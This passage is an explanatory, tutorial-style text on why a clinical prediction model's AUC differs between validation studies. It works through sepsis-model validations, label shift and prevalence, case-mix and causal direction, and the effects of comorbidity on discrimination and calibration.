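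The two studies are compatible because they changed the outcome at different stages. Van Os and colleagues changed the outcome used to train the model, and age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking ranked patients in much the same way whichever codes defined it. Dutta and colleagues changed the outcome used to test the model, which changes who counts as a case and which scores come before onset. In external validation, the change is usually in the test outcome.

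### One score per stay, or every score

A model that updates every 15 minutes produces hundreds of scores during a long stay. Validators can summarise each stay by one score, usually the highest, or evaluate every prediction separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both approaches for the Tufts Medicine study. The researchers tested the general form of Epic's version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis.

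The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86. The prediction-level analysis started two hours after admission and, at each hour of the stay, compared the highest score of the previous two hours with whether sepsis began within the next eight. The average of the hourly AUCs, with more weight given to hours with more patients, was 0.62.

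Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method favours the model. A patient might have a very high score on Monday, a normal score on Tuesday and sepsis on Friday. Monday's score would be a false alarm by the eight-hour standard, but the patient-level analysis discards it. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so most had little time to get a high score. Choosing which score to count also requires knowing when sepsis began, and a clinician looking at an alert can't know that.

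Other studies of version 2 found smaller differences. The figures for Wong and colleagues come from Tuttle and colleagues' summary of their study.

| Study | AUC per stay | AUC per prediction | Prediction window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.62 | 8 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 8 hours |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 | 12 hours |

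The general form of the model may be worse than a locally trained one, but the hour-by-hour method probably accounts for part of the low AUC at Tufts. It compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, which excludes easier comparisons, such as between a new arrival about to develop sepsis and someone recovering on day five. The weights may also matter, because 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, leaving many patients but few cases in the later hours. The AUC of 0.62 is therefore not directly comparable with the other studies' prediction-level AUCs.

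The prediction window is the period within which the outcome must occur for a high score to count as correct. If a patient develops sepsis 10 hours after a high score, that score counts as correct in a validation with a 12-hour window but as a false alarm in one with an 8-hour window.

How a hospital uses the scores can also affect the AUC. Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing for eight hours, the prediction-level AUC fell to 0.53, which is close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms had silenced alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

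### Predictions made after doctors have acted

The best-known dispute about a sepsis AUC is over the first version of Epic's model, which hospitals have been replacing since version 2 came out in 2022. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's information sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

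In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to differences in how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and removed scores where the model's alert came after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

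Other evidence also suggests that definitions account for a good part of the gap. Dutta and colleagues cite another hospital's validation of version 1, which identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of many models, also found higher pooled AUCs when studies used diagnosis codes. It treats the definitions as different prediction targets, so a lower AUC under Sepsis-3 doesn't by itself mean a worse model.

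When a prediction is made matters because a score can rise in response to a doctor's own suspicion. Once someone has ordered a blood culture or antibiotics, the record contains strong hints of sepsis, and a correct prediction is of little use. In a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues, which Dutta and colleagues cite, version 1 had an AUC of 0.62 overall and 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. The lower figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants early warning.

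Version 2 did better on this test, though not on every form of it. At Mass General Brigham, counting only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics lowered the AUC slightly for SEP-1 and not at all for Sepsis-3 or ASE. Counting only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the Sepsis-3 AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Given that drop, Dutta and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis.

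### Rebuilding the cohort

Even with the same outcome definition, two teams may select different patients from the same written criteria. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tested this by rebuilding the cohorts for 38 experiments from 28 studies that predicted death among intensive care patients. All 28 studies used MIMIC, a public database from one Boston hospital, so a perfect description should have produced almost exactly the same patients. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest difference was 11,767 patients, for a study that had reported 10,202.

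One study reported that 12% of its patients died within a year, but 25% died in the rebuilt cohort. Johnson and colleagues think the original team excluded patients who died in hospital and considered this too obvious to mention. Other criteria were ambiguous. "Medical intensive care patients" could mean patients in a particular unit or under a particular team, and these groups differ because some patients are in one team's unit but under another team's care. "At least one heart rate observation" was much easier to reproduce than "excluded patients missing data".

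Johnson and colleagues did not contact the original authors, who could have resolved some of the mismatches, and small differences between database versions prevented exact matches for some studies. But they had already excluded studies whose criteria were impossible to follow. One of the closest matches was for a cohort that a doctoral thesis described in full. They found 10,696 patients, compared with the published 10,066. Only three of the 28 studies had made their code public.

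In the same paper, Johnson and colleagues trained one type of model, with the same inputs, on each rebuilt cohort, which gives an idea of how much such choices can affect an AUC. For death in hospital, the lowest AUC was 0.79, for patients with sepsis and complete data, using the first 24 hours in intensive care. The highest was 0.98, for a cohort in which the model could use data from the entire stay, including the final hours before death. In one group of 11,648 patients, extending the data from 24 to 72 hours raised the AUC from 0.91 to 0.93. These were newly trained models, so the figures don't measure how much a fixed model's AUC would change, but the differences arose within a single hospital and for nominally the same outcome.

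The problem also occurs outside intensive care. *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* tried to rebuild 150 studies from health databases, and in 21% of them the original cohort was less than half or more than twice the size of the rebuilt one. One study of chronic lung disease required more than one confirming test but did not make clear whether the tests had to come before or after the diagnosis.

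### What to check first

Definitions come before statistics, because a confidence interval for the difference between two AUCs is of little use if they measure different things.

1. Compare the outcome definitions, including the source of the diagnosis and the rule for dating its onset. If they differ, recalculate the new AUC with the original definition.
2. Check that both studies use the same unit of analysis and prediction window, and that they treat scores from after the start of treatment in the same way.
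3. Apply the original exclusions one at a time and compare the number of patients and the outcome rate with the published figures. Ask the authors for their code if the numbers don't match, since a predictor that two hospitals extract differently can also cause a gap.
4. Use the optimism-corrected AUC from the original study as the baseline. If the authors report only the uncorrected AUC, expect some loss.
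5. Calculate the standard error of both AUCs and a confidence interval for the difference. If it includes zero, chance remains a possible explanation, and so does any real difference within the interval.
6. Estimate the calibration slope with its confidence interval. A slope clearly below 1 suggests overfitting if the original study was small or its optimism was large.

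## Does outcome prevalence change the AUC?

A change in outcome prevalence, such as from 10% of patients in the original study to 30% in the new cohort, does not by itself change the AUC. But prevalence usually changes because the cohorts differ in some other way, and that difference may also change the AUC.

### Why prevalence alone has no effect

Suppose a hospital flags every patient whose predicted risk, f(X), is above a threshold t. Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the outcome whom the hospital flags. Specificity is the proportion of patients without the outcome whom the hospital does not flag.

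sensitivity = P(f(X) > t | Y = 1)

specificity = P(f(X) ≤ t | Y = 0)

Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the outcome, and specificity only from patients without it. In a label shift, P(X | Y) is by definition the same in both cohorts, so the predictors have the same distribution within each outcome group. The model is also the same, so the predicted risks have the same distribution within each group too. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same at every threshold.

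The AUC compares a random patient with the outcome, X₁, with a random patient without it, X₀:

AUC = P(f(X₁) > f(X₀)) + ½ P(f(X₁) = f(X₀))

This formula does not include the sizes of the two groups, so the AUC stays the same as well. Counting pairs gives the same answer. In the earlier example with five patients, five of the six pairs were in the right order. Duplicating both patients with the outcome raises the prevalence from two in five to four in seven. There are now 12 pairs, with 10 in the right order, so the AUC is still 0.83.

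Validators therefore can't close a gap in AUC by adjusting for prevalence. If they give every patient with the outcome the same extra weight so that the prevalence matches the original study's, the AUC will not change.

### What prevalence does change

The positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged patients who have the outcome. Flagged patients come from both outcome groups, so this proportion depends on the groups' sizes. The table shows results for 1,000 patients using a model with a sensitivity and specificity of both 0.70.

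| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the outcome | 70 of 100 | 210 of 300 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 270 of 900 | 210 of 700 |
| Positive predictive value | 70/340 = 0.21 | 210/420 = 0.50 |
| Negative predictive value | 630/660 = 0.95 | 490/580 = 0.84 |

About four in five alerts are false at 10% prevalence and half are false at 30%, although the model is no better at separating patients with the outcome from those without it.

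Many machine-learning papers also report average precision, or the area under the curve of precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity). A model that ranks patients at random has an average precision equal to the prevalence, whereas its AUC is always 0.5. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 patients who have the outcome and either 100 or 1,900 who don't, with the same distribution of scores within each group. The AUC is 0.934 both times, but average precision is 0.918 at 50% prevalence and 0.463 at 5%. Dividing by the prevalence doesn't make the two values comparable, because it gives 1.8 and 9.3, which reverses their order. Average precision is useful for comparing models on the same patients, but a drop between cohorts with different outcome rates is weak evidence that the model is performing worse.

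Calibration changes too. If prevalence goes from π₀ to π in a pure label shift, Bayes' rule multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

When prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, each patient's odds of the outcome are multiplied by 3.86. A 5% risk becomes 17%, and a 20% risk becomes 49%. The old predictions are now far too low, but this error doesn't show in the AUC. Validators can correct it by adding 1.35, the natural logarithm of 3.86, to every linear predictor, which leaves the AUC unchanged.

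Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use this correction and note that it needs accurate probabilities to start from. They add that developers of medical models often deliberately train them on data where the outcomes are more balanced than in practice. Without a correction, such a model overestimates risk, even if its AUC is high.

### Case-control studies

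Case-control sampling is a clear example of label shift because the researchers set the prevalence themselves. Suppose a cohort has 500 patients with the outcome and 9,500 without it. The researchers keep all 500 and take a random 500 of the others, perhaps because a laboratory test is too expensive to run on everyone. Prevalence rises from 5% to 50%. Because the 500 controls are a random sample of the 9,500, the study estimates the same AUC as the full cohort would, with somewhat more random error. However, its predictive values and predicted risks need correcting before anyone applies them to ordinary patients.

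This depends on selecting cases and controls at random within each group. If researchers recruit healthy volunteers as controls, or only patients with advanced disease as cases, P(X | Y) changes and the AUC will usually be too high. Two case-control studies with the same 50% prevalence can therefore have quite different AUCs.

### Why the two still move together

Outside such designs, something has to cause a change in prevalence. In the ovarian tumour study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, both the prevalence of cancer and every model's AUC were higher at specialist oncology centres. A difference in prevalence alone would have left the AUCs equal. But specialist centres don't receive a random selection of malignant or benign tumours, because other doctors have already decided whom to refer.

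Butler and colleagues give the example of a country that widens its lung cancer screening criteria. Some patients will then be diagnosed at an earlier stage, when they have lost less weight. This changes both the number of diagnosed cancers and the typical characteristics of patients with cancer. A model that relies on weight loss would then be worse at identifying the patients with cancer, and a reader who saw only the two outcome rates might blame prevalence.

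A made-up test shows how referral can raise or lower the AUC. The test is positive in 90% of patients with severe disease and 50% of those with mild disease. It is positive in 30% of people with a different condition that has similar symptoms, and in 5% of everyone else. For a yes/no test, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Setting | Prevalence | Severe, among patients with the disease | Similar condition, among patients without it | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
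|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practice | 10% | 30% | 10% | 62% | 92.5% | 0.77 |
| Hospital A | 40% | 70% | 10% | 78% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| Hospital B | 40% | 30% | 50% | 62% | 82.5% | 0.72 |
| Hospital C | 40% | 70% | 50% | 78% | 82.5% | 0.80 |

The outcome is four times as prevalent in all three hospitals as in general practice. The AUC is higher in hospital A, where referral has concentrated patients with severe disease, and lower in hospital B, where referral has concentrated people with the similar condition. In hospital C, referral has concentrated both groups, and the effects on the AUC largely cancel.

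### Causes and effects

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) proposes a rule for predicting whether a new setting is likely to change the AUC or the calibration. The rule depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors.

Prognostic models usually predict an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. Diagnostic models often work in the other direction, inferring a heart attack already under way from the chest pain and abnormal electrocardiogram it causes.

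Van Amsterdam defines a shift in case-mix more narrowly than most authors do, as a change in how common the causes are while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. Under this definition, a case-mix shift is a covariate shift for prognosis and a label shift for diagnosis, and there is a theorem for each case.

- **Prognosis:** a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated, provided the new cohort contains no kinds of patient that were absent from the old one. The proof is short. If the predicted risk is exactly right for every kind of patient, the average error is zero however many there are of each kind. The AUC has no such protection.
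- **Diagnosis:** sensitivity, specificity and the AUC stay the same, by the argument given above. Calibration does not.

Some predictors are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking leads to both. If the proportion of smokers changes, both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can change, so neither theorem applies.

The prognosis theorem is also weaker than it appears, because no real model is perfectly calibrated. For example, the heart attack model that Riley, Archer and colleagues tested overestimated high risks. In a hospital with sicker patients, more patients would fall in the range where the model overestimates risk, so its overall calibration would worsen without any change in anyone's true risk.

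Still, some real results fit the rule well. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a prognostic model tested in the same population from successively later starting dates. The AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.838 in women and from 0.845 to 0.814 in men. Among men, the average distance between predicted and observed risk was 0.1 percentage points at one year and still only 0.3 points at four years. People at high risk probably had their events early and left the cohort, and those who remained were healthier and harder to tell apart. Measured above 0.5, the men's AUC fell by 9%, the same as the median for related cohorts in the Tufts registry.

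*Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay* pools studies of a laboratory test for a bacterial gut infection. The AUC was 0.99 in studies where fewer than 15% of samples were positive and 0.98 in studies with a higher prevalence. This fits the rule, although the AUC of such an accurate test has little room to vary.

### A simulation with the same prevalence and different AUCs

Van Amsterdam illustrates the rule with three imaginary settings: a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. In the diagnostic half of the simulation, 20%, 33% and 50% of patients have the disease. A single measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 in people without the disease and on 1 in people with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The AUC is 0.76 in every setting, but calibration does change with prevalence. A score of 0.5 is equally likely in both groups, so a patient with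 that score has a risk equal to the local prevalence. A model built in the screening programme would give a hospital patient with that score a risk of 20%, when the true risk is 50%.

In the prognostic half, each patient has a true risk drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and the predictor is that risk on the log-odds scale. The relation between predictor and risk is the same everywhere, so a model built in one setting stays calibrated in the others. The AUC can be worked out from a result in Sadatsafavi, Lee and Petkau (2024), in *Identification of distributions for risks based on the first moment and c-statistic*. Rearranged, it gives the AUC of a calibrated model as

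AUC = ½ + D / [4m(1 − m)]

where m is the mean risk and D is the average difference in risk between two randomly chosen patients, ignoring sign.

| Setting | Distribution of risk | Mean risk | D | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Beta(2, 20) | 9.1% | 0.065 | 0.697 |
| General practice | Beta(5, 10) | 33.3% | 0.133 | 0.650 |
| Hospital | Beta(10, 20) | 33.3% | 0.096 | 0.608 |

In this half of the simulation, prevalence is one third in both general practice and the hospital, although van Amsterdam presents the hospital as the setting with the highest prevalence. Every predicted risk is correct in both settings, yet the AUC falls from 0.650 in general practice to 0.608 in the hospital, a relative change of −28%, because the hospital's patients have more similar risks. Between screening and general practice, prevalence more than triples and the AUC falls by about the same amount, so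 one cannot infer the change in AUC from the change in prevalence.

Debray and colleagues' thrombosis model had a higher AUC in secondary care than in the original cohort, even though outcome prevalence was almost the same.

### How well does the rule hold up?

If diagnostic models have stable AUCs, their AUCs should vary less in new cohorts than those of prognostic models. Van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models from the Tufts registry. The variance of the relative change in AUC was 8.2 times higher for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

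The ratio is large, but it rests on only 16 validations of 11 diagnostic models, so a few unusual ones could have changed it a lot. The significance test also assumes independent, normally distributed results, whereas the registry includes repeated validations of the same models, and its relative changes are skewed towards large losses. In addition, the same change in AUC is a larger relative change for a weaker model. If the diagnostic models started with higher AUCs, they would therefore look more stable whatever the direction of cause and effect. The registry had no usable calibration figures, so van Amsterdam could not test the half of the rule that concerns calibration.

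Better evidence for the rule comes from simulated patients, where researchers can control what changes. In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr and colleagues (2023) compared models that used only causes of cognitive impairment with models that used only its consequences. According to van Amsterdam's account, changing the causes left the calibration of the cause-only models stable but worsened the calibration of the consequence-only models. This supports the reasoning, but simulations can't show how often real hospitals differ only in the causes.

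Several real models break the rule. EuroSCORE is a prognostic model, so its AUC should vary more than its calibration, but its calibration worsened while its AUC showed no steady decline. Surgical care had probably improved, which changed the risk for patients with the same recorded characteristics. If better care lowers everyone's odds by a similar factor, it worsens calibration but leaves the ranking of patients by risk unchanged, which is the pattern predicted by the rule for a diagnostic model. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* reports a similar result for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. Its method improved calibration in outside cohorts with almost no effect on discrimination, apparently because it accounted for differences in care and in unmeasured risk factors.

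Many diagnostic models also use both causes and effects of the disease as predictors. Recent surgery, cancer and oral contraceptives raise the risk of a clot, while a swollen calf and an abnormal D-dimer are effects of one. Debray and colleagues' model uses all five, so neither theorem covers it, and in secondary care both its AUC and its calibration changed. Van Amsterdam acknowledges this problem and suggests that developers use only causes or only effects where they can. For many diseases, that would mean giving up good predictors.

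Van Amsterdam also argues that stable AUC and calibration across several settings prove that the settings were not meaningfully different. This claim is too strong, as a footnote in the same paper shows. Suppose a cohort has a low-risk group and a high-risk group. Lowering the risks in the first group raises the AUC, and moving the risks in the second closer to 50% lowers it, so the two changes can cancel. A calibrated model would then keep both its AUC and its calibration among very different patients. Still, stable results from near-identical hospitals are weak evidence that a model will work somewhere else.

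For readers of validation studies, the rule is most useful as a reason to look at calibration alongside the AUC, but often they can't because calibration wasn't assessed. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models* cites a review of models for the same liver cancers in which discrimination was reported for nearly all of them and calibration was assessed for fewer than half.

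### Do sensitivity and specificity really stay the same?

Sensitivity and specificity commonly vary with prevalence, although medical students learn that only predictive values do. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a teaching article, calls sensitivity and specificity stable "for all intents and purposes" and leaves the exceptions for more advanced readers.

Across 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, covering 416 studies, sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis. The association was statistically significant in eight of the 23. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, and sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. In a larger set of 6,909 studies, higher prevalence was associated with both higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Compared with tests in the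 quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence, tests in the quarter with the highest had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a patient with the disease and 0.47 times the odds of correctly clearing a patient without it.

This is consistent with the proof but shows that its assumption, that P(X | Y) stays the same, often fails. It is weaker evidence about the AUC than about sensitivity and specificity, because they moved in opposite directions. For a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, applying those odds ratios gives 85% and 81%, so their average, which is the AUC of a yes/no test, falls only from 0.85 to 0.83. In studies of CT scans for clots in the lung, prevalence ranged from 25% to 82%. Over that range, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%, but their average fell only from 0.83 to 0.78. These are rough conversions, since a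 full AUC uses every threshold and an average over many tests can hide large changes in some of them.

One reason sensitivity and specificity can move in opposite directions is that some diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. Diabetes, for example, is defined as blood sugar above a certain level. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models such a disease by keeping the cut-off fixed and shifting the population's average. When the average rises, more people have the disease, and a larger share of them are well above the cut-off, where a test detects them easily. A larger share of the people without the disease are just below the cut-off, where false positives are likely. Sensitivity therefore rises and specificity falls, by as much as 30% in the article's example. Referral has a similar effect when family doctors refer only people with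 symptoms or risk factors.

The person reading the test may also matter. A radiologist who expects to find disease may call more of the doubtful scans positive, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity even if the radiologist's ability to tell the scans apart hasn't changed. A model that produces its scores automatically doesn't have this problem, unless its predictors include someone's judgement.

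Doctors also choose different tests for different settings. When a disease is rare, a test needs very high specificity to avoid too many false positives, so the tests used at low prevalence tend to be specific ones. This could create an association between prevalence and specificity across different tests, even if no single test's specificity changed. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the analysis of 6,909 studies ranked prevalence within each meta-analysis.

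If patients with and without the disease stay the same, prevalence can change the measured AUC only through errors in recording the outcome. Suppose a test identifies a disease perfectly, but the validators' records miss 10% of true cases and wrongly label 5% of other patients as cases. Among 10,000 patients with a true prevalence of 5%, the records contain 450 real cases and 475 false ones. More than half of the recorded cases are people without the disease, whom the test correctly classifies as negative, so its measured AUC is only 0.74. With a true prevalence of 40%, there are 3,600 real cases and 300 false ones, and the measured AUC is 0.93. A low AUC at a hospital where the outcome is rare could therefore be due to errors in its records, particularly for a condition like sepsis that has no definitive test. Reviewing a sample of the recorded cases by hand would show how many are false.

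## How do comorbidity and the spread of risk change the AUC?

Comorbidities are diseases a patient has besides the one the model is about. They change the AUC mainly by changing how far apart patients' risks are. If nearly everyone in a new cohort is seriously ill, their risks are similar and the AUC falls, even if every predicted risk is right. If the new cohort adds some very ill patients to a mostly healthy group, the AUC rises. Comorbidity can also make the predictions wrong, and then a lower AUC means the model fits the new patients less well.

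### The spread of the linear predictor

Suppose the linear predictor is normally distributed with mean μ₁ among patients with the outcome and mean μ₀ among patients without it, and has the same standard deviation, s, in both groups. By Bayes' rule, each extra point on the linear predictor then raises the log-odds of the outcome by (μ₁ − μ₀)/s². In a calibrated model the linear predictor is the log-odds, so (μ₁ − μ₀)/s² must equal 1, which means μ₁ − μ₀ = s².

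Now draw one patient at random from each group. The difference between their linear predictors averages s² and has a standard deviation of s√2. The patient with the outcome ranks higher whenever that difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(s²/(s√2)) = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. In the table, the middle column compares a patient one standard deviation above the average with a patient one standard deviation below it.

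| s | Ratio of the two patients' odds of the outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 55 | 0.92 |

The formula does not include prevalence. If a model's s is 1.0 in the original study and 0.7 in a more uniform cohort, its AUC will fall from 0.76 to 0.69 even if every predicted risk is correct. That is a 27% loss in AUC above 0.5, and the worst quarter of related cohorts in the Tufts registry lost about that much or more.

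Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a slightly more general version, Φ(βs/√2), where β is the increase in log-odds per point of the predictor. For the linear predictor of a calibrated model, β is 1. They tested the formula in 1,600 simulated scenarios and found it very accurate until the predicted AUC reached about 0.8 to 0.9. For a model of death within 30 days, fitted to real data from 9,298 people in Ontario with a heart attack, the formula gave 0.855 and the actual AUC was 0.853. It was less accurate for a model that used only age, giving 0.790 when the actual AUC was 0.759, probably because age was further from a bell curve than the full linear predictor.

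The spread of risk also depends on whether risk factors occur in the same patients. Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017, *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*) simulated two predictors that each multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5 per standard deviation. When they raised the correlation between the predictors from −0.2 to 0.4, keeping the averages, standard deviations and effects fixed, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.68. So if diabetes and kidney disease both raise the risk, and each is equally common in two cohorts, risk will be more spread out in the cohort where the same people have both. The usual table of baseline characteristics would look the same for both cohorts.

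A stronger positive correlation between predictors can also lower the AUC. This happened when one predictor raised the risk and the other lowered it. It also happened when Kundu and colleagues fixed the predictors' averages within each outcome group, because two correlated predictors then partly duplicate each other's information. In all of these simulations the AUC rose and fell with the standard deviation of the linear predictor, so that standard deviation summarizes case-mix better than any list of separate characteristics.

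### A cohort that mixes two groups

Real cohorts often consist of groups with very different risks, and a single bell curve describes them badly. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give an exact formula for such mixtures, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions:

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the patients with the outcome, and qⱼ is group j's share of the patients without it. Cᵢⱼ is the concordance, or the probability that a random patient with the outcome from group i ranks above a random patient without it from group j. When i and j are the same group, Cᵢⱼ is the AUC within that group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of clinical machine learning, gives the two-group version of this formula.

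A made-up model predicts an average risk of 20% for patients with a certain comorbidity and 2% for patients without it. Every individual prediction is right, and the AUC is 0.70 within each group. The bell-curve model with s = 0.74 in each group gives cross-group concordances of 0.998 and 0.03, which are extreme because patients with the comorbidity nearly always rank above patients without it. The table shows what happens when the share of patients with the comorbidity rises from 30% to 80%.

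| Patient with the outcome | Patient without the outcome | Concordance | Share of pairs, 30% comorbid | Share of pairs, 80% comorbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comorbid | Comorbid | 0.70 | 21% | 75% |
| Comorbid | Not comorbid | 0.998 | 60% | 23% |
| Not comorbid | Comorbid | 0.03 | 5% | 2% |
| Not comorbid | Not comorbid | 0.70 | 14% | under 1% |

The AUC is the sum of each concordance multiplied by its share of the pairs, which comes to 0.85 in the first cohort and 0.76 in the second. The AUC's excess over 0.5 therefore falls by 26%, although calibration is still perfect. In the first cohort, three in five pairs compare a comorbid patient with the outcome to a healthier patient without it, which is an easy comparison. In the second, three in four pairs are between two comorbid patients, whom the model separates only moderately well.

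The same calculation for other shares shows that more comorbidity can also raise the AUC.

| Share with the comorbidity | Prevalence of the outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 2.9% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 7.4% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 11.0% | 0.82 |
| 80% | 16.4% | 0.76 |
| 100% | 20.0% | 0.70 |

A model developed where 5% of patients have the comorbidity would appear to improve at a hospital where 30% have it, with its AUC rising from 0.78 to 0.85. Sicker hospitals have lower AUCs over only part of the range of comorbidity prevalence, so the direction of the change depends on how common the comorbidity was in the original study as well as at the new hospital.

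A stable AUC across hospitals is, by itself, weak evidence that a model is good. Suppose the developers had left the comorbidity out of this model and kept the other predictors. All four concordances would be 0.70, and so would the AUC at every hospital. But the model would rank patients worse than the full model at every hospital that had patients with and without the comorbidity, and its average predicted risk would be wrong wherever the share of comorbid patients differed from that in the original study.

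Differences between real groups are usually smaller than in the made-up example. Kallus and Zhou fitted a model to the Framingham heart data and found an AUC of 0.768 among men and the same among women. The model ranked a man with the outcome above a woman without it 79.5% of the time, and a woman with the outcome above a man without it 73.7% of the time. Changing the proportion of men would barely change that model's AUC. A change as large as the one in the made-up example requires a group with a much higher risk, such as people with advanced cancer among general patients.

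*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that a model can rank patients well within every group and still have a poor overall AUC if it places the groups in the wrong order relative to each other. For instance, a model that underestimates risk in everyone with kidney disease may rank those patients correctly among themselves but still put many of them below healthier people who never have the outcome.

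### When a comorbidity stops varying

A predictor can help rank patients only if they differ on it. If a model adds 0.8 to the linear predictor for diabetes, then in a diabetes clinic it adds 0.8 to everyone's score, which doesn't change their order. A yes/no predictor with weight b that is present in a proportion p of patients contributes b²p(1 − p) to the variance of the linear predictor, ignoring its correlation with other predictors. This contribution is greatest when half the patients have the condition. It is about a third as large when 90% have it, and zero when everyone does.

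In Debray and colleagues' thrombosis model, D-dimer results did more than cancer to widen the spread of risk in secondary care, where the AUC was also higher. An abnormal D-dimer has a weight of 2.43. The share of patients with one went from 69% to 52%, closer to half, which raised its contribution to the variance from 1.26 to 1.47. Cancer was more common in secondary care (13% against 6%), but its weight is only 0.50, so its contribution went from 0.01 to 0.03. When comparing baseline tables, differences in the predictors with large weights therefore deserve the most attention, whether or not other differences look striking.

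When the outcome is rare, the variance is only a rough guide to the AUC. A comorbidity has the same variance whether 20% or 80% of patients have it, but in the made-up example the AUC is 0.84 at 20% and 0.76 at 80%. At 20%, most patients with the outcome have the comorbidity and most patients without the outcome don't, so it separates the two groups well. At 80%, most patients in both groups have it, so it separates them less well.

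This kind of change is a covariate shift, so it leaves the model sound.

### When other diseases resemble the outcome

The spectrum effect is a change in the accuracy of a test or model that occurs when the kinds of patients with the disease, or without it, change. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978, warning that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Many authors call it "spectrum bias". *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses "effect" because a test's accuracy normally varies between groups of patients, and this variation need not come from a badly designed study.

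Comorbidity produces a spectrum effect when it makes patients without the outcome look like patients with it. B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a marker of heart strain, helps doctors diagnose heart failure, but kidney failure and high blood pressure in the lungs can raise it too. Suppose a BNP-based score ranks a patient with heart failure above a patient with neither heart failure nor kidney failure 80% of the time, but above a patient with kidney failure alone only 60% of the time. If 10% of the patients without heart failure have kidney failure, the AUC is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.78. If 40% of them do, as might happen at a hospital with a dialysis unit, the AUC falls to 0.72, even though the prevalence of heart failure and the patients who have it are the same.

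If the model includes kidney disease with the right weight, its predictions can stay accurate while the AUC falls. Without a term for kidney disease, the model will overestimate the risk for people whose BNP is high because of their kidneys, and the overestimation at the top of the range will get worse as the number of these people grows. A spectrum effect can therefore be harmful, although reports of validation studies sometimes treat it as harmless.

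Comorbid conditions may also cause false negatives in patients who do have the disease, according to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, which examines biopsies for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*.

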